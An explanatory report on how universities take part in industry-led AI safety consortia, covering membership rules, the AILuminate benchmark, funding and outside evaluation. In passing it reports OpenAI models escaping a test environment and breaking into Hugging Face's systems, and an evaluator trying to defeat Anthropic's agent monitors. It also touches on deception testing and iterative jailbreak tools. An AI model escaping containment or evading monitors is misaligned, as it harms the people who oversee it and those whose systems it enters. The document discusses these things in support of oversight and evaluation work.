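# What universities contribute to industry-led AI safety consortia

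## What are industry-led AI safety consortia, and how do universities take part in them?

An industry-led AI safety consortium is a group that works on the risks of AI and is founded, funded or governed mainly by companies. These groups write benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems), publish guidance on safe development, share warnings about new dangers and fund research. The best known are the Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI, MLCommons and the AI Alliance. Some admit only companies, while others also admit universities, charities and public agencies.

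University researchers take part in nearly all of this work, as members, directors, authors, advisers and grant recipients. People disagree about what role they play. A professor may be checking the companies' products, making the companies look careful, or doing work the companies would otherwise pay their own engineers to do. The role affects how far a consortium's conclusions can be trusted, and it depends a good deal on who admits the academics and on what terms.

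### Why rival companies set up joint bodies

The reason companies give most openly for working together is technical. Some knowledge is useful to every AI developer but sold by none of them, such as how to measure whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. Shared work on this kind of knowledge is called pre-competitive research. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they promised to promote safety research, standards and independent evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). The Forum now concentrates on severe risks to the public, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. One of its three mandates is to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information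 about these risks. This sharing is useful because a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model has good reason to think that its rivals' models will soon have it too.

Outside pressure is the other big reason companies work together. An accident at one company damages the reputation of all of them, and a company that is cautious on its own loses ground to less cautious competitors. Common standards ease both problems and let companies help write the rules before a government does.

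The latest plan reflects a mix of these motives. In September 2026, amid rising public fear about AI, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but dropped the idea when a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

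That history is evidence against the view that companies build such bodies only to keep government away. The planned authority could still be weak, because unlike FINRA it would have no federal regulator supervising it. Its power to certify auditors would also give the companies a say in who is qualified to audit them.

Many companies in the AI Alliance build on models that anyone can download, and the trade association that the AI Alliance has since set up warns that regulation could block such models. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported another new body in July 2026.

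### The main bodies and who may join them

The Frontier Model Forum has no university members because universities do not meet its first admission requirement. Under the criteria in the Forum's *Membership*, which date from 2024, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum defines these as general-purpose models that outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. An applicant must also have safety reviews that can delay or stop a release, and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The criteria also require member firms to support third-party evaluations and independent studies, so the Forum needs outsiders even though it does not admit them. Academics mostly take part from outside, for instance through the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum lists among its initiatives.

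The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded in 2016, is far more open. Organisations may apply at any time, and the board decides on each application. Technology companies, civil society groups and academic institutions set it up with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and its laboratory DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, according to the partnership's *Transparency and Governance*. It only just counts as industry-led. Non-profit directors hold as many board seats as company directors, but companies paid for the launch and supplied 53% of the revenue in its 2025 accounts.

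Its 2025 list gives 141 partners. How many of them are academic depends on the rule. If the term covers universities and any faculty, centre or laboratory that belongs to one or more of them, the answer is 23, or about one partner in six. Another six sit on the border:

- the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy
- Fraunhofer IAO, a German applied-research institute
- the Innovation Center for Artificial Intelligence, a Dutch research network
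- Mila, a Quebec institute that a University of Montreal professor founded
- Responsible AI UK
- the Alan Turing Institute

Including them brings the total to 29, or one in five. The Partnership on AI's own "Academic" label on its website covered 26 partners in mid-2026, including Fraunhofer and the Dutch network but not Mila. In September 2026 the Partnership added two more, one of them the University of Washington's computer science school.

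Nearly all of the 23 are parts of universities rather than whole universities. Harvard's member of the Partnership is its Berkman Klein Center, the University of Waterloo's is an image-processing laboratory, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has two, its Media Lab and its Initiative on the Digital Economy. Judging by their names, many of these centres also study law, ethics, journalism or robotics, and only a few seem likely to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which works on AI safety directly, is something of an exception.

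MLCommons is an engineering consortium that grew out of a benchmark for AI hardware speed. It now also runs AILuminate, a benchmark for the risks of AI systems. According to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, faculty at non-profit academic institutions apply as individuals, pay nothing and gain full benefits after six months. They may then vote, chair working groups, co-lead papers and sit on the advisory board. Under the 2025 fee schedule, a company with 500 or more employees paid $90,000 to join and another $90,000 a year. A non-profit or government body of that size paid the same but could not vote. This difference suggests that MLCommons wants professors for something other than dues, most likely their expertise and time.

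IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance in December 2023. It named 57 organisations at its launch, 18 of which were universities or colleges of universities. (This count leaves out two close cases, a Bulgarian computer science institute and a computing project that Boston University and Harvard operate.) Most of the 18 joined as whole institutions. The alliance's founding aims include safety benchmarks, but also open models, software for AI chips and the training of students.

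Membership in the AI Alliance is by invitation only, according to its *Join our community*. Dartmouth College, a founding member, joined after an IBM manager who had once been a researcher there contacted one of its engineering professors. The members had not yet settled what membership involved. *Administrators, professors discuss Dartmouth’s entry into AI Alliance* (The Dartmouth, 2024) quotes the provost, David Kotz, asking, "What are the rights and responsibilities of every member of the group?" Later entrants may have had a clearer idea. Stony Brook University (2026) announced that it was joining to work on Project Tapestry, an effort to develop frontier models across many countries. That is a concrete task, but it involves building models rather than checking them.

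By comparison, the US government runs a large consortium through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST founded the AI Safety Institute Consortium to bring companies, universities and other organisations into its work on measuring AI. In May 2026 it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, widened its aims to include innovation and adoption, and called for new members beyond the 280 or more it had already recruited. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* explain that only legal entities may join, so professors can't join as individuals. NIST screens each applicant, and each member must sign a research agreement that names every participant, even those who help informally. The consortium's six task groups draft testing standards, templates for documenting AI systems and similar material. FedScoop observed that the consortium's activities in its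 first two years had been unclear.

The NIST consortium also does not evaluate commercial products. Being founded by a public agency frees a consortium from company control, but it does not put the academic members in a position to judge companies' products.

These memberships overlap, so adding the totals would count some members more than once. Cornell and Berkeley belong to both the Partnership on AI and the AI Alliance. MLCommons and the Partnership were founding members of the Alliance, and the Partnership admitted MLCommons as a partner in 2026.

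### Six ways to take part

"Member" is only one of the positions that an academic can hold, and often not the most influential.

| Position | What the academic does | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional member | Joins formally, in person or through a university or centre; attends, and in some bodies votes | Partnership on AI, AI Alliance, MLCommons |
| Board director | Oversees strategy, money and admissions | Academics were among the first non-profit directors of the Partnership on AI |
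| Working-group author | Drafts a benchmark, standard or report alongside company staff | MLCommons |
| Adviser | Gives opinions that the body is free to ignore | The Partnership on AI has an expert advisory group on AI and the economy |
| Grantee | Runs a project on the consortium's money, with no membership or vote | Frontier Model Forum, through its fund |
| Contractor | Does a defined task for a fee | Any consortium or member company that buys in help, for example to probe a model before release |

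Academics' options for opposing a decision depend on their position. A director can vote against it. An author can take their name off the document, which may hurt its credibility because readers notice who signed. An adviser can resign, though outsiders may never learn that the advice went unheeded. Grantees and contractors have little say in how the consortium is run, and a contractor may not even own the results. But a grantee often has more freedom over their research than a working-group author, who has to agree on a text with engineers from the companies whose products it concerns.

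### Three roles, and how to tell them apart

A position says little about the purpose that an academic serves. There are three main candidates.

An independent evaluator can test a company's product and publish the result without the company's consent. If academics in a consortium play this part, they should choose which products to test and how, and their publications should name the products and give results for each. Some of those results should be bad for a member company. Unfavorable findings should be published about as quickly as favorable ones, and their authors should still have access afterwards. A long record with no unfavorable results would be a warning sign, but not proof, that the academics lack independence, since the products might be good or the tests easy.

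A legitimacy provider is a participant whose main effect is to make a body or its conclusions look more credible. If universities played this role in a consortium, their names would probably appear in the launch announcement and in the companies' dealings with legislators, but much less often in the minutes. The consortium would recruit academics more for prestige than for relevant skill. The most telling sign would be that academics' objections didn't change decisions. A board whose professors have stopped a bad policy deserves some of the trust that their presence brings. Unearned credibility doesn't require dishonesty, since a professor may join in good faith, attend two meetings a year and never learn how the company uses the membership.

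Research labour is work that a company would otherwise have to pay for or do itself, such as writing benchmarks, running studies or training staff. If this is what universities contribute, the output should be tools and data that member companies use, on problems the companies picked, with university salaries or public grants covering much of the cost. Students who work on the projects would tend to take jobs with the members. This need not be bad for the public, since a good safety benchmark is useful whoever wrote it, but it becomes a problem when people mistake the labour for scrutiny of the companies.

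One way to apply all of these tests at once is to ask what a consortium would lose if all its academics left. It might lose critical findings that nobody else would publish, public confidence, or many hours of unpaid work.

An academic's contribution is often some of each, because one person can fill all three roles. For example, a computer scientist might join MLCommons free of charge and spend a year helping to write a safety benchmark, which is research labour. The companies gain legitimacy when they cite the benchmark and mention her university. If she also uses a public grant that year to buy ordinary access to several companies' models, finds that one gives out dangerous instructions and publishes the finding, she is an independent evaluator in that work. The tests for each role apply to pieces of work rather than to people, so a consortium would be wrong to cite her evaluation as evidence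 that her work on the benchmark was independent.

### Four kinds of independence

The term "independent" is as confusing as "member", because a researcher can be independent of a company in one way and tied to it in another.

- Independence of money depends on who pays for the work, and on whether the researcher's salary, laboratory or students would suffer if a company were displeased.
- Independence of access means being able to reach the thing under study, whether a model, its records or the data behind it, without needing a company's permission.
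- Independence of agenda belongs to the researcher who chooses the question, the method and the system to test.
- Independence of publication means that the researcher may publish whatever the work turns up, after at most a short delay. A contract that guarantees this gives the researcher a publication right.

Researchers can be independent of a company in some respects but not others. A professor on a state grant who studies an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement has independent money but depends on the company for access, and perhaps for permission to publish. A grantee of a company fund may have company money and a topic from the fund's call for proposals, but a firm right to publish. Anyone can download an open model and study that copy for years, even if its developer dislikes the results, whereas a company can close a researcher's account on a model that runs only on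 its own servers. Governments can also impose restrictions. NIST, for example, limits what members of its consortium may say publicly about the consortium.

An independent evaluator is defined by its access and its right to publish. Control of the research agenda matters almost as much, since a company that picks the question can steer an otherwise free researcher towards a harmless one. Funding is not part of the definition, because a company-funded scientist with secure access and a firm right to publish can still report that the funder's product is dangerous. Whether such scientists do so as often as others is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the terms of a contract.

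## What work do academics do for these consortia?

Academics help design and check what the consortia produce, but paid contractors did most of the routine work in the best-documented case, AILuminate. This MLCommons benchmark grades chatbots on how often they give harmful answers. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its first full version in enough detail to show roughly who did what.

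### How MLCommons built AILuminate

An MLCommons working group, open to anyone but made up mostly of researchers and engineers, split its work into eight workstreams led by volunteers. The group settled design questions by consensus, while MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions.

The group wrote a standard that defines 12 hazards. Five are physical (violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons such as nerve gas), five are non-physical (nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation and intellectual property), and two, sexual content and specialised advice, count as hazards only in some settings. For each hazard, the standard separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Medical or legal advice, for example, is acceptable if it carries a disclaimer, whether or not it is accurate.

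MLCommons then bought the test questions, called prompts. It considered more than 25 possible suppliers, invited six to make full proposals and hired three. The English version has 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half for official grading, with 1,000 per hazard in each half. Some imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. MLCommons has published a tenth of the practice set and shares the rest on request. It keeps the official set secret because a developer who saw those prompts could train a model to refuse exactly them, which would make the grade almost meaningless.

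People cannot read 12,000 answers for every chatbot, so a group of language models judges them. MLCommons trained some of these models for the task on human judgements that it bought, with two companies supplying the raters. Three raters labelled each sampled answer as violating the standard or not, and the majority decided the label.

Each model on the jury has an adjustable threshold based on its uncertainty, which is measured by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the two possible verdicts, "safe" and "unsafe". A model that gives "safe" a probability of 99% has an entropy of about 0.06, while one that gives it 55% has an entropy of about 0.69, close to the maximum. Moving the threshold changes how the jury treats uncertain verdicts. MLCommons tuned the jury to let through as few harmful answers as possible, so it also marks many harmless ones as unsafe. MLCommons also keeps the exact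 models and the rule for combining their votes secret, because a developer with a copy of the jury could use it to filter a chatbot's answers and get a perfect score.

MLCommons bases a chatbot's grade on the percentage of its answers that the jury finds unsafe, divided by the same percentage for a reference system. To set the reference, it takes the two best-scoring models among those that are small (under 15 billion parameters) and fairly open, and uses the worse of their two scores. If 2% of the reference's answers are unsafe, a chatbot at 1% is "Very Good", one at 2% is "Good", one at 3% is "Fair" and one at 6% is "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold, which is at most 0.1% unsafe answers, or 12 in 12,000. No system had reached it when the benchmark came out.

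So "Good" means about as safe as a good small model that anyone can download. A group that includes the industry's own engineers chose by consensus how much to ask of the industry. Academics could have pushed for a standard based on how much harm is tolerable, but Ghosh and colleagues do not record whether anyone did.

### Who signed the paper

The paper has 102 authors. Just over a third list a university, counting five who also list another employer.

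| Affiliation | Main authors | Other contributors | Chairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 3 | 30 | 2 | 35 |
| Company | 13 | 32 | 1 | 46 |
| Non-profit | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Government | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Independent | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 22 | 77 | 3 | 102 |

Academics make up one in seven of the main authors but two in five of the other contributors. The first author works at Nvidia and the second at MLCommons. Of the five addresses for correspondence, three belong to companies and two to MLCommons. But two of the three chairs are professors, Percy Liang of Stanford and Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology. The third, Peter Mattson, is from Google.

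These counts are a poor measure of effort. The paper lists most names in random order and does not attribute sections to people, so readers cannot tell from it whether a contributor spent an afternoon or a year on the work.

One piece of work clearly came from a university. Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford, studied chatbots' answers about suicide and self-harm, using psychiatrists' knowledge to catch bad answers that an ordinary rater would miss. It also developed a way to sort prompts by how much suicidal thinking they reveal. MLCommons treated this as an exploratory study that a future release might use, so the version 1.0 grades do not depend on it.

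The research-labour description therefore only partly fits AILuminate. Writing prompts and rating answers were the obvious uses for cheap academic labour, but MLCommons paid firms to do both. Volunteers checked some prompts, but 15 people looking at 30 to 50 each could have covered only about 3% of the total. Academics seem to have supplied expertise in definitions and test design, on time that their universities presumably paid for. The companies would otherwise have had to buy that expertise, which is expensive, but the subsidy is smaller than the length of the author list suggests.

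### How good the benchmark is

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) later tried to measure how far people can rely on benchmarks like this one. Their paper, *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead someone deciding whether to use a model, and 196 precautions against them. They then scored 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100, and they call the result BenchRisk.

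Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. A precaution cuts one or both, and the benchmark earns points for the risk removed. For example, a developer who can run a test as often as it likes can tune a model until it passes. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts testing on demand, which lowers the likelihood to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. The severities and likelihoods are expert guesses. When five of the researchers separately scored another benchmark, they agreed only moderately.

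AILuminate had the highest average score, 74, against 61 for the runner-up and 41 for MLCommons' earlier version. Its weakness is comprehensiveness, where it scored 51. Users can ask a general-purpose chatbot anything, and no set of prompts comes close to covering every possible request. In a questionnaire attached to the AILuminate paper, the benchmark's makers reported that they had not prominently warned users about low coverage or compared their prompts with those that real users type.

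Another weakness is that language models helped write some of the prompts. This may favour some of the tested chatbots or disadvantage others, and only an experiment could show which.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge further limits. AILuminate tests one question and one answer at a time, follows American cultural norms and had no public comment period. Its margin of error can span more than one grade. It also leaves out skilled attackers, and a side study suggests that this matters a lot. PRISM Eval, which is a company and not one of the universities, built a tool that keeps rewriting a prompt until a model complies. The success rate of its prompts rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

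The BenchRisk scores deserve some skepticism. Six of the study's 11 authors had also co-written the AILuminate paper, and the questionnaire attached to that paper was an early version of the BenchRisk list. A benchmark is likely to do well on a checklist that its makers were drafting at the time. The criticisms are easier to trust than the top ranking, since the authors had no obvious reason to invent them.

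BenchRisk also shows a conflict between academic habits and the consortium's needs. Most of the other benchmarks came from university researchers, who publish their test data so that others can repeat the work. Those benchmarks scored close to zero on longevity because developers can train on the published questions. AILuminate scored 75 on longevity because its questions are secret, which makes the grades harder to game but prevents outside scientists from rerunning the official test. The academics in the consortium are therefore helping to make a benchmark that is less open than their profession usually expects.

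### What the AI Safety Fund has bought

The Frontier Model Forum supports outside researchers through the AI Safety Fund, which its four founding companies and several philanthropists set up in late 2023. According to AI Singapore's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2024), the fund was meant to pay mainly for new ways of testing models for dangerous abilities. This is a fairly clear example of research labour, since the companies need such tests for their own releases.

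In the second round 11 projects shared a little over $5 million, and four of the 11 grantees are universities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*:

- The California Institute of Technology is working on the detection of biological threats that mimic natural proteins.
- Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.
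- The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer.
- The University of Toronto is studying how sanctions can regulate groups of AI agents.

The other seven are specialist firms and research organisations, including Apollo Research, FAR.AI and SecureBio. The Forum did not publish the size of each grant, but if the money was split evenly, the universities received about $1.9 million in total.

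The AI Safety Fund paid $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, in 2024. The grants covered biosafety tests, methods for handling dangerous abilities and ways of spotting deceptive AI behaviour. The Fund approached the grantees itself instead of holding an open competition. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* said that the Fund would publish the grantees' names that July. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) repeats the totals but does not list the 12, so the universities' share of the round remains unclear. The two grantees whose finished work the report describes, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, are not universities.

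Both grantees built biology benchmarks. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many with laboratory photographs, about practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported that the data and related papers were awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. At least one paper has come out since; *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites it.

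The university grants are harder to connect to publications. The closest match for Toronto's topic is *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a paper on cooperation and punishment among language models. It acknowledges funding from the German research ministry, Schmidt Sciences and several others, but not the AI Safety Fund, and it came out months before the Forum announced the Toronto grant. If the projects began when the Forum awarded the money, in November 2025, they are only now finishing, so it would be unfair to conclude much from the lack of clearly linked publications.

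The grant terms also affect what a university can do with the money. The AI Safety Fund's call for research on AI agents, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation* (2024), limited grants to one year and $500,000 and required projects to study frontier models in the versions companies had already released. A doctorate takes several years, so such a grant suits a laboratory with existing staff, or a specialist firm, better than a professor who wants to train a student. The call promised that criticism of the funders would not count against an applicant. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the Fund's remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent bottlenecks, which sounds more like commissioned work than support for a field.

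The Forum also receives unpaid advice, which barely shows in its accounts. The Frontier Model Forum report describes "bi-monthly" meetings (every two months, or possibly twice a month) of biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies, and three of the Forum's policy papers drew on those meetings. In a letter in the report, the executive director thanks experts from academia, among others, for lending their time. The report does not name them or give their hours, but this kind of advice may well be worth more to the companies than some of the grants.

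### Money and computing power from the companies

The Fund is small compared with the revenue of even one AI company. It totals between $10 million and $12 million, part of which came from philanthropists. The Daily Bruin's *UCLA’s AI company ties come with responsibility. Researchers must reckon with that* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of about $50 billion for OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue, which works out to more than $10 million every two hours.

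Revenue is not safety spending, so this comparison shows only what the companies could afford. Philanthropic grants are a fairer comparison. A single $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy pays for the *FAR.AI Grant Program*, which funds academics and independent researchers. Open Philanthropy also gave University of Maryland professor Furong Huang $1 million to study how models evade safety rules, according to TRAILS's *Huang Awarded Open Philanthropy Grant to Study Evasive AI Behavior*. Her grant is twice the maximum a project could request under the Fund's call on AI agents.

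Companies give more through their own programmes. OpenAI started NextGenAI in March 2025 with $50 million in research grants, computing funds and access to its models. The 15 founding institutions were mostly universities, including Harvard, MIT and Oxford. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025), is mostly about using AI to speed up research and improve teaching, for example by helping to diagnose rare diseases and digitise old library texts. Very little of this is safety work. The programme brings OpenAI skilled users and goodwill, and gives the universities tools they would otherwise have to pay for.

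Some of the largest sums go to hardware. UCLA opened a $125 million semiconductor hub in 2026 with Meta, Broadcom and three other companies, according to the Daily Bruin.

In October 2026 Nvidia made the biggest recent gift for safety research, promising British researchers $250 million worth of computing power, spread evenly over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) lists the recipients as Imperial College London, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab and BOLD, a laboratory that Imperial, Oxford and University College London founded. Imperial had not said which projects would benefit.

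On paper this is more than 20 times the size of the AI Safety Fund, and computing power is what university laboratories most often lack. But the figure is the value of a service, not cash. Researchers will reach the computers through Nvidia's British cloud partners, so the donation also brings business and trained users to firms that sell Nvidia's technology. It does not cover salaries, and research groups cannot do much with the computers without engineers.

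Companies also fund programmes they don't run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project, which pays for research on keeping AI systems under human control. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's contribution alone is larger than the second round of the Forum's Fund. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project, but the institute does not state their contributions.

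The project's first 60 grants came from more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. One supports economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives might control AI systems. Another supports two Stanford researchers, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who want to make the training of models more predictable. This is basic research that companies are unlikely to use directly in their next releases, and the institute, not the companies, ran the selection, so "research labour" is mostly the wrong description of these grantees' work.

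Small amounts of company funding can also affect what academics write. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024), a long paper by a large group of academics, began at a workshop that Meta organised, and Meta paid for some of their travel. According to the acknowledgements, the company had no editorial input. Meta was then the best-known American publisher of open models and had a large commercial interest in the paper's subject. The academics may well have reached the same views without its help, but they might not have written the paper that year.

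### The people universities train

Trained people may be the most valuable thing companies get from universities. According to the *AI Index Report 2024* (Maslej, Fattorini, Perrault et al., 2024), 70.7% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went into industry in 2022, while 20% took academic jobs. In 2011, each share was about 41%. These figures cover all of AI and do not separate consortium members from other employers.

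Universities and taxpayers pay much of the cost of that training, and companies pay some of it. In one British example, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* acknowledges support for one author from both the company Five AI and a doctoral training centre funded by a public research council.

The movement of researchers from universities to companies also distorts the author count for AILuminate. Alicia Parrish signed that paper as a Google DeepMind employee, but she had earlier led development of BBQ, a well-known test for social bias, at New York University. Counting by employer credits her skill to Google. If the 102 authors could be sorted by where they learned to build benchmarks, the universities' share would surely be much larger.

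The consortia probably cause little of the movement of graduates into industry. Salaries and computing power would attract graduates even if MLCommons closed. A working group may speed up the move a little, because a year of calls lets engineers from Google and Nvidia assess a student as a potential hire. These records don't show how often that happens.

### What academics get in return

The academics who take part would reasonably say that they get something in return for their work. They receive data, computing power and influence over how the world tests AI, some of which is very hard to get any other way.

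The clearest recent example is *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark by researchers at Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State University, together with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The universities dealt with the companies directly, not through a consortium, and company staff co-wrote the paper. The benchmark contains 898 real software flaws. For each one, an AI agent receives an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into a working attack. For the main experiments, the researchers used the companies' trusted-access programmes with the models' safeguards switched off, because they could not measure a model's ability to attack if it refused to try. A professor with an ordinary account could not have run those experiments.

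Academics can also gain influence by building something that companies choose to use. *CyberGym* (2025), a Berkeley benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on flaws in 188 software projects, now appears in the system cards (the documents in which companies report a new model's test results) for Claude, Kimi and GLM. The companies get this work for free, and a university group gets to decide part of what they measure and publish. Most academics would probably accept this arrangement.

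Academics gain less from joining MLCommons. Members of the working group helped write definitions that companies and governments may adopt, and the two professors who serve as chairs presumably had more say than most. Academics do not have to join to use the practice prompts, which outsiders can get on request.

Academics can also influence standards outside industry-led bodies. The EvalEval Coalition, which has 400 members, is hosted by the University of Edinburgh, the company Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI. It built a common format for recording test results, so that scores from different laboratories can be compared. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has adopted the format, according to the charity adviser Founders Pledge, which has granted the coalition $63,000 for a public dashboard of results.

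## Can academics evaluate the companies' products independently?

University researchers can independently test any AI model the public can use, and many do. Tests that need more than a customer's access require the company's permission. Companies have mostly given that permission to specialist non-profits, small firms and government institutes. In the best-documented case of academics working inside a company's study, they had real freedom, but on terms the company set.

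### What an outside evaluator needs

Academics' most basic need is access to the products. Anyone with an account can send a chatbot questions and record the answers, which evaluators call black-box testing. That is enough to show that a product gives dangerous advice. To show what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards, a tester needs a version with the safeguards switched off, like those used in ExploitGym.

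Other questions are about the company more than the model, such as whether staff would notice an AI agent misbehaving on the company's own computers. To answer them, an evaluator would need to see internal systems, read records such as incident reports and talk to staff, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

Testers also need legal protection. Trying to make a model misbehave can break the terms of use that every customer accepts, so a company that dislikes a test can close the tester's account or threaten to sue. In August 2021, Facebook similarly disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it had to protect users' privacy under an order from the Federal Trade Commission. A Commission official replied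 that the order allowed good-faith research in the public interest.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes "safe harbors" for AI research. These would protect people who test in good faith and follow established practice, but not careless testers.

Money is a smaller obstacle for modest tests, since a public grant can pay for an ordinary account. Deep assessments take skilled people much longer, and the company being assessed is the obvious source of funding. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs.

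An evaluator who has seen confidential material can rarely publish before the company reads the draft. Companies have good reasons to remove trade secrets or instructions for an attack, but they can also use this review to remove embarrassing findings. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore recommend that the evaluator keep editorial control and state whether any deletion affects the conclusions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes sending the full findings only to the company and to a body that oversees the evaluators. That might suit a professional auditor, but an academic whose career depends on publishing would gain little from it.

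If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer controls access completely. Its contracts and terms of use also determine much of an evaluator's legal risk and freedom to publish. It controls the evaluator's funding only if the evaluator accepts its money. Developers lose most of this control when a model is open, but they still control the records of how they trained it.

### Who does the testing now

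People use the phrase "third-party evaluation" loosely. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, reserves it for independent work and uses "second-party" for evaluation under contract. By that definition, much of the outside testing that companies arrange before a release is second-party.

Specialists do most of this arranged testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the outside testers of one AI developer. SecureBio tested for biological risks, Apollo Research tested for deceptive behaviour, and METR, a non-profit, tested whether the model could automate AI research or sabotage work. Government institutes in the United States and Britain tested for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The evaluators could publish independently only after the company had reviewed the text and possibly removed parts of it.

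Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice across the industry as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few had early or privileged access, usually under confidential contracts. Evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, so even without a threat they would understand that a harsh report might prevent them from doing another evaluation.

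Two assessments in 2026 went much deeper, both by specialist organisations rather than universities. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let the investigators extend their visit from two days to six, but they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

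Professors have been more prominent in writing the rules for such work. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and several Stanford professors. They ask for access equal to that of a company's own senior risk staff, more than one evaluating organisation, protection from retaliation and a time limit on deletions. They also want evaluators to refuse payment that depends on the findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, about a quarter of whom list a university affiliation. Others work for organisations that would be natural candidates to carry out the audits, such as METR and Apollo Research.

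Universities probably do little of the work that requires privileged access for practical reasons. A company that wants a model tested before release needs experienced engineers who can start at short notice and keep the work confidential. A university laboratory has doctoral students who need to publish papers, and the university's lawyers may not agree a contract before the model is released.

Academics are freer when they use public access, but companies have less reason to act on what they find. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academia and specialist organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

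That figure probably overstates how often companies ignored a warning. The researchers counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and credited the finding, so an unannounced fix would not count. Still, an outside scientist usually cannot tell whether a company has made an unannounced fix or done nothing.

### The auditors in the White House accord

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a four-point safety plan with the White House that included independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported. The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor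 model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a staff group that watches over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put basic company standards for those controls into force and, if possible, have independent directors meet to check that the company is complying |

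The companies must therefore hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. None of the promises with deadlines covers publishing the result.

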